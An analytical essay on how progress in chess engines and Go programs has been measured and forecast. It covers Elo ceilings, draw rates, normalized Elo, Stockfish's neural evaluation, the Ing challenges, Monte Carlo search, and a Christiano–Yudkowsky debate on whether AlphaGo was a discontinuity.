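Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates a ceiling of about 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues that a strong enough player can steer any game to a draw, so nobody can gain rating points by beating it. This is a good argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't establish where it is, and Friedel gives no calculation for his estimate. Around 2010, a reader who commented on the article had calculated a ceiling of 3800 by extrapolating the rise in draws between engines as their ratings went up and their games got slower. The reader now thinks 3700 may be closer.

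But draw rates can also give a far higher estimate of the maximum rating. A poster in the forum thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo* plotted draw rate against rating for people and engines together, and the line reached 100 percent at about 5200. The poster considered this a minimum because they expected the curve to flatten before reaching 100 percent.

These two estimates use the same kind of evidence but differ by at least 1,400 points, partly because draw rates don't depend only on strength. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they also vary with the time control and with how drawish the openings are, so data from different events can give quite different lines. A draw rate also can't go above 100 percent, so the line has to bend somewhere, and the estimate depends on where it bends.

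Extrapolating from search depth gives the highest of these estimates. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself at depths of 6 to 20 plies. He estimated a gain of about 66 points per ply and put the 20-ply version at 2894. Extending that gain to 80 plies, the length of a 40-move game, gives about 6,900. Games between engines last longer, and for a 64-move game the same method gives about 10,000.

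This assumes that the 80th ply is worth as much as the 20th, which there is good reason to doubt after the earlier experiments on search depth. If each further ply were worth 5 percent less than the one before, the 80-ply engine would be rated about 4,100. At 10 percent less, roughly the rate at which the gains shrank in Heinz's matches with Fritz, it would be rated about 3,500. The assumption about how much each further ply is worth can account for the whole gap between Regan's range and 6,900.

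The estimates also come from different rating pools, so part of the disagreement is only about where each list sets its zero. They define perfect play differently too. A player that never turns a draw into a loss but otherwise picks at random among the drawing moves would never lose, but it would often drift into awkward positions and rarely beat a strong engine. Another player, equally perfect in theory, could choose the drawing moves that gave its opponent the most chances to go wrong, and it would win more games and earn a higher rating.

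### Unbalanced openings, game pairs and normalized Elo

Engine testers need to know whether a new version is better than the previous one, even while the ceiling question is unsettled. In an August 2020 test recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926* (2020), two versions of Stockfish played 39,272 games at a longer time control and drew 87 percent of them. The better version led by less than two rating points.

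The usual remedy is to start games from openings that are bad for Black. This gives White real winning chances, and the pair of games is fair because each engine plays both sides of the opening. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820* (2023), Stockfish's developers were by then testing with a collection of openings that give White an advantage of roughly a pawn. The forum thread *Stockfish* reproduces the results of a May 2025 test in which only 49 percent of 177,720 games were draws.

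The advantage has to be the right size. If it is too small, both games of a pair end in draws, and if it is too large, White wins both. Either way, the engines tie and the pair doesn't show which one is better.

In the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, by 54½ to 45½. Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 19* lists 18 wins for Stockfish and 9 for Leela, all as White. White won both games in eight of the 50 pairs. Stockfish won ten pairs, Leela won one, and both games were drawn in the other 31.

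Counting pairs instead of games removes the wins that came from the opening. Stockfish won only twice as many games as Leela but ten times as many pairs.

Normalized Elo, a measure from the mathematician Michel Van den Bergh whose paper Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* lists, keeps all the games but adjusts for how much the results vary:

normalized Elo = 347 × (s − 0.5) / σ,

where s is the average score per game and σ is the standard deviation of a single game's result. The constant makes small gaps equal to ordinary Elo when there are no draws. With paired games, testers work out σ from the pair results, so that the opening's bias towards White cancels.

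In the example with 90 percent draws, σ is 0.153 and the normalized gap is 91 points, compared with 28 in ordinary Elo. The normalized gap is larger because results vary less from game to game when most games are drawn, which makes the same score easier to distinguish from chance. Distinguishing a score of 54 percent from chance takes about 600 games with no draws, but about 56 when nine in ten games are drawn.

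For the 2020 final, the four ways of counting give very different leads:

| Measure | Stockfish's lead over Leela |
|---|---|
| Elo, all games | 31 |
| Normalized Elo, from pairs | 102 |
| Elo, decisive games only | 120 |
| Elo, decisive pairs only | 400 |

All of these help a tester who wants to compare two engines today. They cause problems for someone who wants a trend over decades.

Unbalanced openings widen the rating gaps between engines, so a list that adopts them will show faster progress from that date even if the engines keep improving at the same pace. If testers adjust the openings again whenever draws become too common, the gaps stay wide and the chart may never show the engines approaching a ceiling.

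The openings also limit the rating lead an engine can show. Pohl (2026), who compiles such openings and tests Stockfish with them, reports that Black won only 41 of 39,000 games. If Black never wins, an engine can at best win every game as White and draw every game as Black. That 75 percent score corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points, however much stronger the engine is.

Pair ratios have no upper limit, but they become unstable when the weaker engine wins few pairs. If Leela had won two pairs in the final instead of one, with Stockfish still on ten, the 400 points in the table would have been 280. Pair ratios and normalized gaps also can't simply be added across generations of engines. If engine B beats engine A by ten pairs to one, and engine C beats B by the same margin, those results don't show how C would do against A.

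### Stockfish's neural evaluation

In August 2020, Stockfish made a large change to how it evaluates positions, which provides a good test of which measures register a jump. Until then, its evaluation function was a formula built from chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned. The new one was a small neural network trained on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and runs fast enough on an ordinary processor.

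Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the new evaluation and the old one. In the second match, each side had twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one.

| | One thread, 60,000 games | Eight threads, 40,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 45% | 61% |
| Lead in Elo | 93 | 89 |
| Lead in normalized Elo | 131 | 156 |
| Lead in Elo, decisive games only | 181 | 271 |
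| Pairs won for each pair lost | 3.6 | 5.9 |

With more computing power, the neural network's advantage shrank slightly in Elo but grew on every other measure. Someone extrapolating to still faster computers could therefore predict that the gap between the two evaluations would narrow or widen, depending on the measure.

The Stockfish project announced that Stockfish 12, released that September, was the first version to use the network by default. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports a gain of 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, with at least ten game pairs won for each one lost. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a chart of the project's own tests that turns sharply upwards when the network was introduced.

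The 130-point jump was small when measured in years of progress. According to the Stockfish release notes, Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to DeepMind's neural-network program AlphaZero two years before, a gain of about 75 points a year. At that rate, 130 points would have taken 1.7 years. They took about eight months, so the discontinuity was about one year of progress.

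The SSDF list shows no jump. Stockfish 10 led it at the end of 2019 with a rating of 3529, and Stockfish 12 led a year later with 3573 on the same type of computer. That 44-point gain is slightly less than the list's average yearly gain. The Stockfish project itself reported a gain of about 180 points between the two versions, 50 from Stockfish 10 to 11 and another 130 from 11 to 12.

Slower games probably explain some of this difference, since they produce more draws. The SSDF also tested against a range of other engines, while the project's figures come from Stockfish playing older versions of itself, which tends to exaggerate gains. The same pattern holds over a longer period. According to the Stockfish notes for version 14, from 2021, it was at least 400 points stronger than the Stockfish of 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. The top SSDF rating rose by 212 points over those five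 years, even with a change to faster hardware.

Pair ratios tell another story. The table gives the gain of several Stockfish releases over the one before.

| Release | Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | 130 | at least 10 |
| Stockfish 15 (2022) | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | up to 46 | 4 |
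| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The neural-network release of Stockfish gained far more Elo than the others. Its ratio of game pairs won to lost is about level with those of Stockfish 15 and 16, neither of which introduced a comparable change of method. The lower ratios since then don't necessarily mean that progress has slowed, because more unbalanced openings would let both sides win more pairs, which would lower the ratio. There is no comparable series for normalized Elo from before 2020, so one can state the size of the gain but not how far it was ahead of trend.

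The rating lists contained no sign of the change, but there were signs elsewhere. Shogi (Japanese chess) programmers had already used this type of network, and AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in 2017 with a neural evaluation, though on special hardware. At the end of July 2020, about a week before the official change, an experimental neural version scored 112 points above Stockfish 11 in a 1,000-game test. A poster in the forum thread *SPCC* guessed that ordinary Stockfish would need about three years to catch up.

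When Stockfish's developers deleted the old evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the engine's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The network added about 90 points when it was introduced, and the rest of the lead came gradually as the developers trained better networks, so measuring only the initial jump would miss most of what the new method contributed.

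### Top ratings in 2026

No single number now describes the best chess engine. Stockfish 18 alone has ratings almost 500 points apart:

| List | Date | Type of chess | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL Fischer Random | 5 September 2026 | Shuffled starting positions | 4093 |
| Pohl | 5 December 2026 | Unbalanced openings | 3875 |
| CCRL Chess324 | 5 September 2026 | Shuffled, with kings and rooks in their usual places | 3829 |
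| CEGT 40/20 | 15 February 2026 | Ordinary chess | 3612 |

The two CCRL figures come from Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The CEGT figure, which put Stockfish 18 in fourth place, comes from Schüle. On Pohl's list, a development version of Stockfish from November has the highest rating, 3920, and Stockfish 19 is rated 3905. Reckless 0.9.0 leads the Fischer Random list at 4101. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this strong no longer have realistic ratings on the human scale.

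The lists also show different rates of progress. The top SSDF rating rose by only 13 points from 2020 to 2023, the list's last three years. Chessdom's *New record* gives Stockfish's rating on the Top Chess Engine Championship list as 3707 in about April 2025, and that of Stockfish 13, from February 2021, as 3522, a gain of about 45 points a year. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 in June 2023 and version 19 in September 2026, or 29 points a year.

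At that last rate, Stockfish would reach Friedel's ceiling of 4000 on Pohl's list around the end of 2029. Sixteen engines on the Fischer Random list had passed 4000 within weeks of Friedel's article.

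## Computer Go before AlphaGo, and the forecasts made from its ranks

In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the strongest Go program still needed an 11-stone handicap to beat trainee professionals. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat a professional without a handicap. For most of the time between those matches, Go programs had no equivalent of the chess rating lists. Forecasters could extrapolate mainly from the handicaps that programs needed against strong players and, later, from the ranks that programs earned online.

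### The Ing challenges

The longest early record comes from prizes that the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered. The winner of its yearly computer tournament could challenge three young players, usually trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan, and won a prize by taking two games out of three. The handicap started at 17 stones and fell each time a program succeeded. Winning without a handicap would have earned 40 million Taiwanese dollars, then more than a million US dollars. Nick Wedd lists the results on computer-go.info, his website about matches between people and Go programs:

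| Year | Program | Handicap | Games the program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 | 0 of 3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | 0 of 3 |
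| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | 0 of 3 |

Grace estimates progress at a bit under one stone a year and calls it jumpy. Some of the jumpiness came from the rules, since the handicap could only fall two stones at a time. The opponents also varied, and in 1995 they were youth champions aged nine and ten.

From 1991 to 1997 the handicap fell by six stones. At that rate, programs would have played the trainees on even terms in 2008. A forecaster in 2000 would have seen the same six stones spread over nine years and predicted 2017. Programs reached roughly that level in 2012, so extrapolating the handicap worked fairly well over a long period.

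The programs' strength at any one time was much harder to estimate. In July 1997 HandTalk lost to the professional Janice Kim despite a 25-stone handicap, four months before it beat the trainees with 11. Wedd's rules for converting handicaps into ranks, in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of Computer Go programs*, give about 19 kyu for the July game and 6 kyu for the November match. Another page on computer-go.info puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu. These estimates are up to 18 ranks apart, or 18 years of progress at a rank a year.

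Part of the difference comes from how well the opponent knew the program. Wedd thinks someone who keeps playing the same program can improve against it by nine stones or more. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur, gave HandTalk a 17-stone handicap and won. The same year Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Before 2006, forecasters couldn't predict the strength of Go programs from the speed of the next computer, as they could in chess. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on average, over five times as many as a chess player, so the number of positions grows far faster with each additional move searched. Programs also lacked a good evaluation function, because the value of a Go position depends on which stones will eventually survive, as IEEE Spectrum (2014) explains.

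David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). His program instead recognised about 1,100 patterns and used them to pick five or ten moves to consider. Progress therefore depended on how quickly programmers could add knowledge of the game. Wedd says that faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

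Monte Carlo tree search changed this. Rémi Coulom used it in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, and that September Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related method called UCT. The program plays thousands of quick, largely random games from the current position to the end, where it can easily count who won. These games are called playouts. The program keeps the results in a tree of positions and uses them to decide where to look next. At each position in the tree, UCT picks the move with the highest value of

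w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that have tried the move, w is how many of those the side to move won, N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. On leaving the tree, the program adds one new position, plays the game out and updates the counts along the path. When its time is up, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

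Suppose a position has had 1,000 playouts. Move A has won 330 out of 600 and move B has won 50 out of 100. With c at 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.63, so the program tries B next even though A has a higher win rate. If B keeps losing, its score soon drops below A's.

This method needs no formula for judging unfinished positions, and extra processors can simply run more playouts. Faster hardware began to help again, and programs improved quickly against professionals. These are the earliest wins over a professional at each handicap on Wedd's list:

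| Date | Program | Professional's rank | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8 dan | 9 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4 dan | 8 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 1 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 9 dan | 4 |

The handicap fell by five stones in 3.6 years, or about 1.4 a year. A forecaster who extended that trend in March 2012 would have expected an even game in early 2015. But professionals were still giving the best programs four stones in 2015, with mixed results. The same calculation in September 2015, using the whole period since 2008, puts an even game in 2021.

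These dates depend on a few single games, and the table counts a win over a 1 dan professional the same as one over a 9 dan. The hardware varied too. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores for its first win, while Crazy Stone ran on eight cores for its two wins.

### Zen's climb on KGS

KGS, an online Go server, provided a better record because programs there could play many rated games against people. Zen, written by a Japanese programmer who used the name Yamato, played its first KGS tournament in April 2009, according to *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2009). A blog post by Chris Ball, forwarded to a mailing list by Leitl (2012) in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012.

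Another version, Zen19D, was about a rank ahead. It ran on six linked computers and played fast games, at about 15 seconds a move. It reached 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012. The forum user yoyoma estimated in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that programs typically lost about one stone in slower games. A chart that mixes the two versions would therefore show progress that came only from a change in playing conditions. In Grace's own data, Zen rose by close to one dan a year on KGS.

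Two polls on the same forum show how well people could forecast from this record. In the first, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year. Zen19D did so in nine months, and 15 of the 19 had chosen the correct option, six months to a year.

In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) started the second poll, on when computers would reach 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years. One commenter wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown, while another thought that everything depended on a new breakthrough. Reaching 7 dan took three years and ten months, until 28 January 2016, and nobody had voted for the option of three to five years.

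The voters had much the same evidence both times and presumably reasoned similarly. Their method worked for one rank and failed for the next, though nothing in Zen's ranks up to March 2012 indicated that it was about to stop improving.

### From 6 dan to the champion

Suppose a forecaster in March 2012 wanted to know when a program would reach the level of a 9 dan professional. The European table of ranks puts an amateur 6 dan at 2600 points, and both an amateur 7 dan and a professional 1 dan at 2700. Each further professional dan adds 30 points, so a professional 9 dan is at 2940.

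That is nine ranks above Zen, and at one rank a year it would take until 2021. But Zen's recent ranks had each been worth 100 points, and at 100 points a year the 340-point gap would take only 3.4 years, until 2015. The two forecasts use the same program, table and past record. They differ because the first allows eight years for the eight professional steps, which together are worth only 240 points.

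The forecaster could also assume that Bradley–Terry strength grows by a constant factor each year. The European formula gives a player with r points a strength proportional to 1/(3300 − r)^7. Rising from 5 dan to 6 dan multiplies strength by (800/700)^7, or about 2.5. Rising from 2600 to 2940 multiplies it by (700/360)^7, or about 105. At a factor of 2.5 a year, that would take about five years.

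| What grows steadily | Yearly gain | Time needed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 rank | 9 years | 2021 |
| European points | 100 points | 3.4 years | 2015 |
| Strength | 2.5 times | 5.0 years | 2017 |

Handicaps support the forecast in the middle row. Wedd's conversion makes a professional dan worth a third of a stone and a professional 9 dan equal to an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, Zen was three stones short of a professional 9 dan, and a gain of one stone a year again gives 2015. AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol the following March, so this forecast looks excellent.

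Some of that is luck. A 6 dan rank on KGS may correspond to fewer than 2600 European points. Wedd describes KGS ranks as slightly weaker than European ones, and two matches suggest the gap is larger. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan with about 2540 points, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Under the European formula, a program that wins one game in four against him has about 2415 points. Eight games are too few to be sure, but starting from 2415 moves the 2015 forecast to 2017.

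The target was also too low. The highest rank is 9 dan, but the players who hold it differ in strength, so the champion is stronger than a typical 9 dan. If he were 100 points stronger, the forecast based on points would move from 2015 to 2016, and the one based on strength would move from 2017 to 2019. The forecast based on ranks wouldn't change, because he would still be 9 dan.

The same gain in European points also represents a larger increase in strength at higher ranks. The 100 points from 1 dan to 2 dan multiply strength by 1.8, while the 100 points from 2840 to 2940 multiply it by 5.6. A program that kept gaining 100 points a year would have to improve faster and faster by this measure.

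The largest problem is that Zen didn't gain 100 points a year after March 2012, and its best rank stayed at 6 dan. Using newer data would have made the forecast worse. Someone who redid the calculation in September 2015 with Zen's average gain since mid-2009, about 80 points a year, would have predicted the end of 2019. With only the gain since 2012, the answer would have been never.

The conversion to points or stones was still useful because it showed that the best programs were only about three to five stones weaker than the best professionals. That gap was far smaller than the gains programs had made since the 1990s, and a new method might close it all at once. Measured in ranks, the same gap was nine ranks, which made it look nearly twice as large as Zen's whole climb from 1 dan.

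### What people predicted

People had been forecasting a computer Go champion since at least the 1990s, mostly by judgement:

| Date | Forecaster | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Weakness of existing programs | 2097 or later |
| August 1997 | Players of an online betting game | Market odds | 60% chance before 2020 |
| Before 2016 | David Levy | Difficulty of programming Go | About 2035 |
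| June 2011 | A forum user | Zen's recent progress | About 2021 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Extrapolated trend | 2015 |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Judgement | About 2024 |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |

Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", for a computer to beat humans at Go, because a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. That was good evidence that programs were weak, but it didn't show how fast they would improve. Three weeks later, *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, a betting game. Its players' forecasts were much closer to the actual date, though they had no better information about the programs.

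Levy recalled his forecast in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before AlphaGo played Lee. He says he had once picked 1997 as the year a brute-force chess program would first beat a reigning champion. For Go, he expected programmers to struggle to put expert knowledge into a program, because expert players couldn't explain why one move was better than another. This was a fair description of the programs of the 1990s, but Monte Carlo programs needed much less of that knowledge, and neural networks could learn it from game records without an explanation.

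Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, thought the methods used for chess might also work for Go. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, told other programmers that by October 2007 Hsu was organising a student project at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to test hardware and software for Go. If the ideas worked, Hsu wanted to make a full-scale attempt to beat the best players.

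A 1997 bet concerned a much lower level of play. Darren Cook had asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. In the forum poll *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and 7 picked the computer. Tromp won the bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0 in a shortened match in December 2010, but he lost a rematch against Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

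Tromp was therefore right by about a year, but the result doesn't show exactly when programs reached 1 dan. He had risen to 2 dan since making the bet, so the program had to be stronger than either man had assumed in 1997. Zen, probably the strongest candidate, already held 3 dan on KGS in 2010, but its author had declined to let it play.

Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made the only forecast in the table that extrapolated a measured trend. In 2011 he predicted superhuman play in four years. This was very close, though again partly by luck, since progress on KGS slowed soon afterwards. Grace (2020) argues in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that superhuman play arrived in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

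Coulom made his forecast after the slowdown, when Alan Levinovitz interviewed him at a Tokyo tournament for a Wired article. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) summarises the article. Coulom expected to wait about another ten years. He had done as much as anyone to bring Monte Carlo search to Go and knew the leading programs well, but his forecast was further off than Yamashita's from three years earlier. His estimate was reasonable if programs kept improving through small refinements of the same method.

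The only source for Bowling's answer is the recollection of the researcher who asked him, published after AlphaGo's first win. According to the same account, specialists in game AI had agreed at a meeting about a year before that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. This was perhaps the most useful forecast, because it considered the effect of a large company's effort. The trend in ranks left that out, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all of the earlier programs.

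After the Fan Hui match, Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine* that the field had not expected such progress for about another ten years. That was true of Coulom but not of Yamashita or Bowling, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field systematically. Before the news about Fan Hui, the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of a program beating a professional at 30 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

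### Predicting expert moves

While ranks on KGS stayed flat, neural networks were getting better at predicting expert moves. Researchers trained the networks on records of strong players' games and tested how often a network's first choice matched the expert's move. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published an eight-layer network that matched 44 percent of expert moves on one set of games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, without any search it won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program that did search.

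Later that month Chris Maddison and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a larger network that correctly predicted 55 percent of expert moves, about as many as a human 6 dan. AlphaGo's network later reached 57 percent. Most of the improvement in prediction from Clark and Storkey's network to AlphaGo's was therefore public ten months before the match with Fan Hui.

Accuracy at predicting expert moves doesn't translate directly into playing strength. Many positions have several good moves, so even a perfect player would often disagree with the expert. Accuracy may not even rise steadily with strength. Michael Harré found that Go players' moves became easier to predict from the nearby stones as skill rose, until players were near professional level, and then became harder to predict. A forecaster therefore couldn't have projected champion-level play by extending the rise in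 accuracy from 44 to 55 percent.

But a network that often finds the expert's move can help a Monte Carlo program by directing its search towards a few good candidates, so that fewer playouts go to bad ones. Within days of Clark and Storkey's paper, Yamashita posted about it on the computer Go mailing list, and a headline in MIT Technology Review that month said neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players". Wedd dates programmers' interest in these networks to late 2014.

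In September 2015, a forecaster could have known that programs were perhaps four stones behind professionals, that their old method had stalled, and that a new method had gone within a month from beating GNU Go to matching a 6 dan player's accuracy at predicting moves. These facts were a good reason to give a sudden jump a substantial probability, though they didn't show when it would happen.

The first public programs to combine strong networks with search came too late to inform the forecasts. Facebook's researchers described Darkforest in November 2015, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but before DeepMind announced it. Darkforest's strongest version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than the program had been a few months before. Zen19X, a new version of Zen, reportedly used neural networks as well. It reached 7 dan on KGS on 28 January 2016, one day after DeepMind's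 announcement, and was the first program to do so.

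## How far ahead of trend AlphaGo was

AlphaGo reached the level of the best human Go players a few years earlier than expected from the old trend, and then kept improving. By October 2017, it was as far above Lee Sedol on DeepMind's rating list as Lee had been above the best earlier programs. Estimates of its lead over the trend range from nothing to more than ten years, depending on the version of AlphaGo and the scale used.

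### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. From 9 to 15 March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

At the end of that year, an anonymous player called Master began beating top professionals online. Scientific American reported that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. By 4 January 2017 it had won all 60 of its games, including three against the top-ranked Ke Jie, though nearly all of them were fast games. In May it beat Ke 3–0 in a full-length match. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without human examples.

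The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the second of DeepMind's two AlphaGo papers in Nature. The figure for Crazy Stone is approximate and comes from Google DeepMind (2017). GPUs are graphics processors that also run neural networks quickly, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Program | Date | Rating | Chips used in play | Result |
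|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | about 1,900 | | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 60–0 against professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against Master |

Most of these ratings come from games between programs. Silver and colleagues added the results of the Fan and Lee matches to tie the ratings to human players, because AlphaGo's would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Those two matches total only ten games.

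### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier programs and added two neural networks. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the policy network predicts the next move, which lets the program concentrate on a few candidate moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program doesn't have to rely only on playing the game out to the end.

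At each position in the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. In the earlier example of UCT, move A had won 330 of 600 playouts and move B 50 of 100, and the program tried B next because it had explored B less. Suppose the policy network gives A a probability of 40 percent and B only 2 percent. With c at 1, A scores 0.57 and B 0.51, so the program stays with A. A bad move can go almost unexamined if the network gives it a low enough probability.

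DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from expert games, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned from self-play games too.

AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs and started from random play. Its search usually found better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger. In its first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 at the end of the run. The 5,185 rating belongs to a larger network that trained for 40 days.

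Accuracy at predicting expert moves, the best early sign of AlphaGo, would have been misleading here. The three-day network played much better than a similar network trained on human games, even though it matched fewer professional moves in one set of games (49 percent, compared with 54 percent).

### Christiano's two estimates

In September 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI is likely to advance. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo as a sudden jump. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to work out its size.

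Christiano first measured progress in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and he put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger, about what one would expect after four years, and he attributed one of those stones to extra hardware. He put AlphaGo Fan within one or two stones of the best humans. By this measure, beating the champion was not a large departure from the trend.

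The later versions were further ahead of trend. Christiano credited the final system with about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead. He subtracted three for hardware and estimated that the system was about six years ahead. Since DeepMind's method probably overstated the gains somewhat, he settled on about five years.

After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's chart equated one stone with about 230 Elo points, and Christiano thought the earlier trend was closer to 200 points a year. The final system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 system. On that trend, it made 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. He lowered the figure to between seven and nine years because at least two of the years came from better hardware during play, and because self-play exaggerates the gaps between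 the strongest versions. He later said his best guess was probably ten.

His estimate had doubled to ten years within one conversation. About two of the extra years come from the slower assumed trend, since 3,200 points take 14 years at 230 points a year and 16 at 200. Another year comes from subtracting two years for hardware instead of three. The rest is mostly rounding, apart from the last step from a range of seven to nine years up to ten, which he didn't derive. He did concede that he had understated the gap up to Lee's level. By AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, only his final guess makes AlphaGo a substantial discontinuity.

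The starting point is also uncertain. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone for its first Nature paper, so the version it tested was probably from around 2015 rather than 2012. This matters little if programs barely improved in those three years, as the ranks on KGS suggest. But if someone had expected progress to resume from the 2015 level, AlphaGo would have beaten their forecast by about three years more than Christiano's figures imply.

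### Whether the scale was chosen afterwards

Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that people who later converted the record into handicap stones might have been trying scales until one made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked how the chess record would look in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap, and doubted whether the earlier programs had really been 5 dan under normal conditions.

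*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider debate, illustrates the general worry with an AI whose IQ triples every year. It gets a paper in a minor journal the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. A later plot of the logarithm of its IQ would show perfectly steady progress, but that trend would have been little help to people who didn't yet know what to plot.

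Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed amount of Elo, and that the Go graph he had posted dated from before AlphaGo. He was right about the graph, which comes from Grace's 2013 report. It measures programs by rank, and Go players had been recording programs' progress in handicap stones since the Ing prizes, so the scale was not invented to explain AlphaGo away. However, a forecaster in 2014 had the graph but not the Elo calculation, which relied on the 230 points per stone from DeepMind's 2016 paper and Christiano's own 2021 estimate that the trend was 200 points a year.

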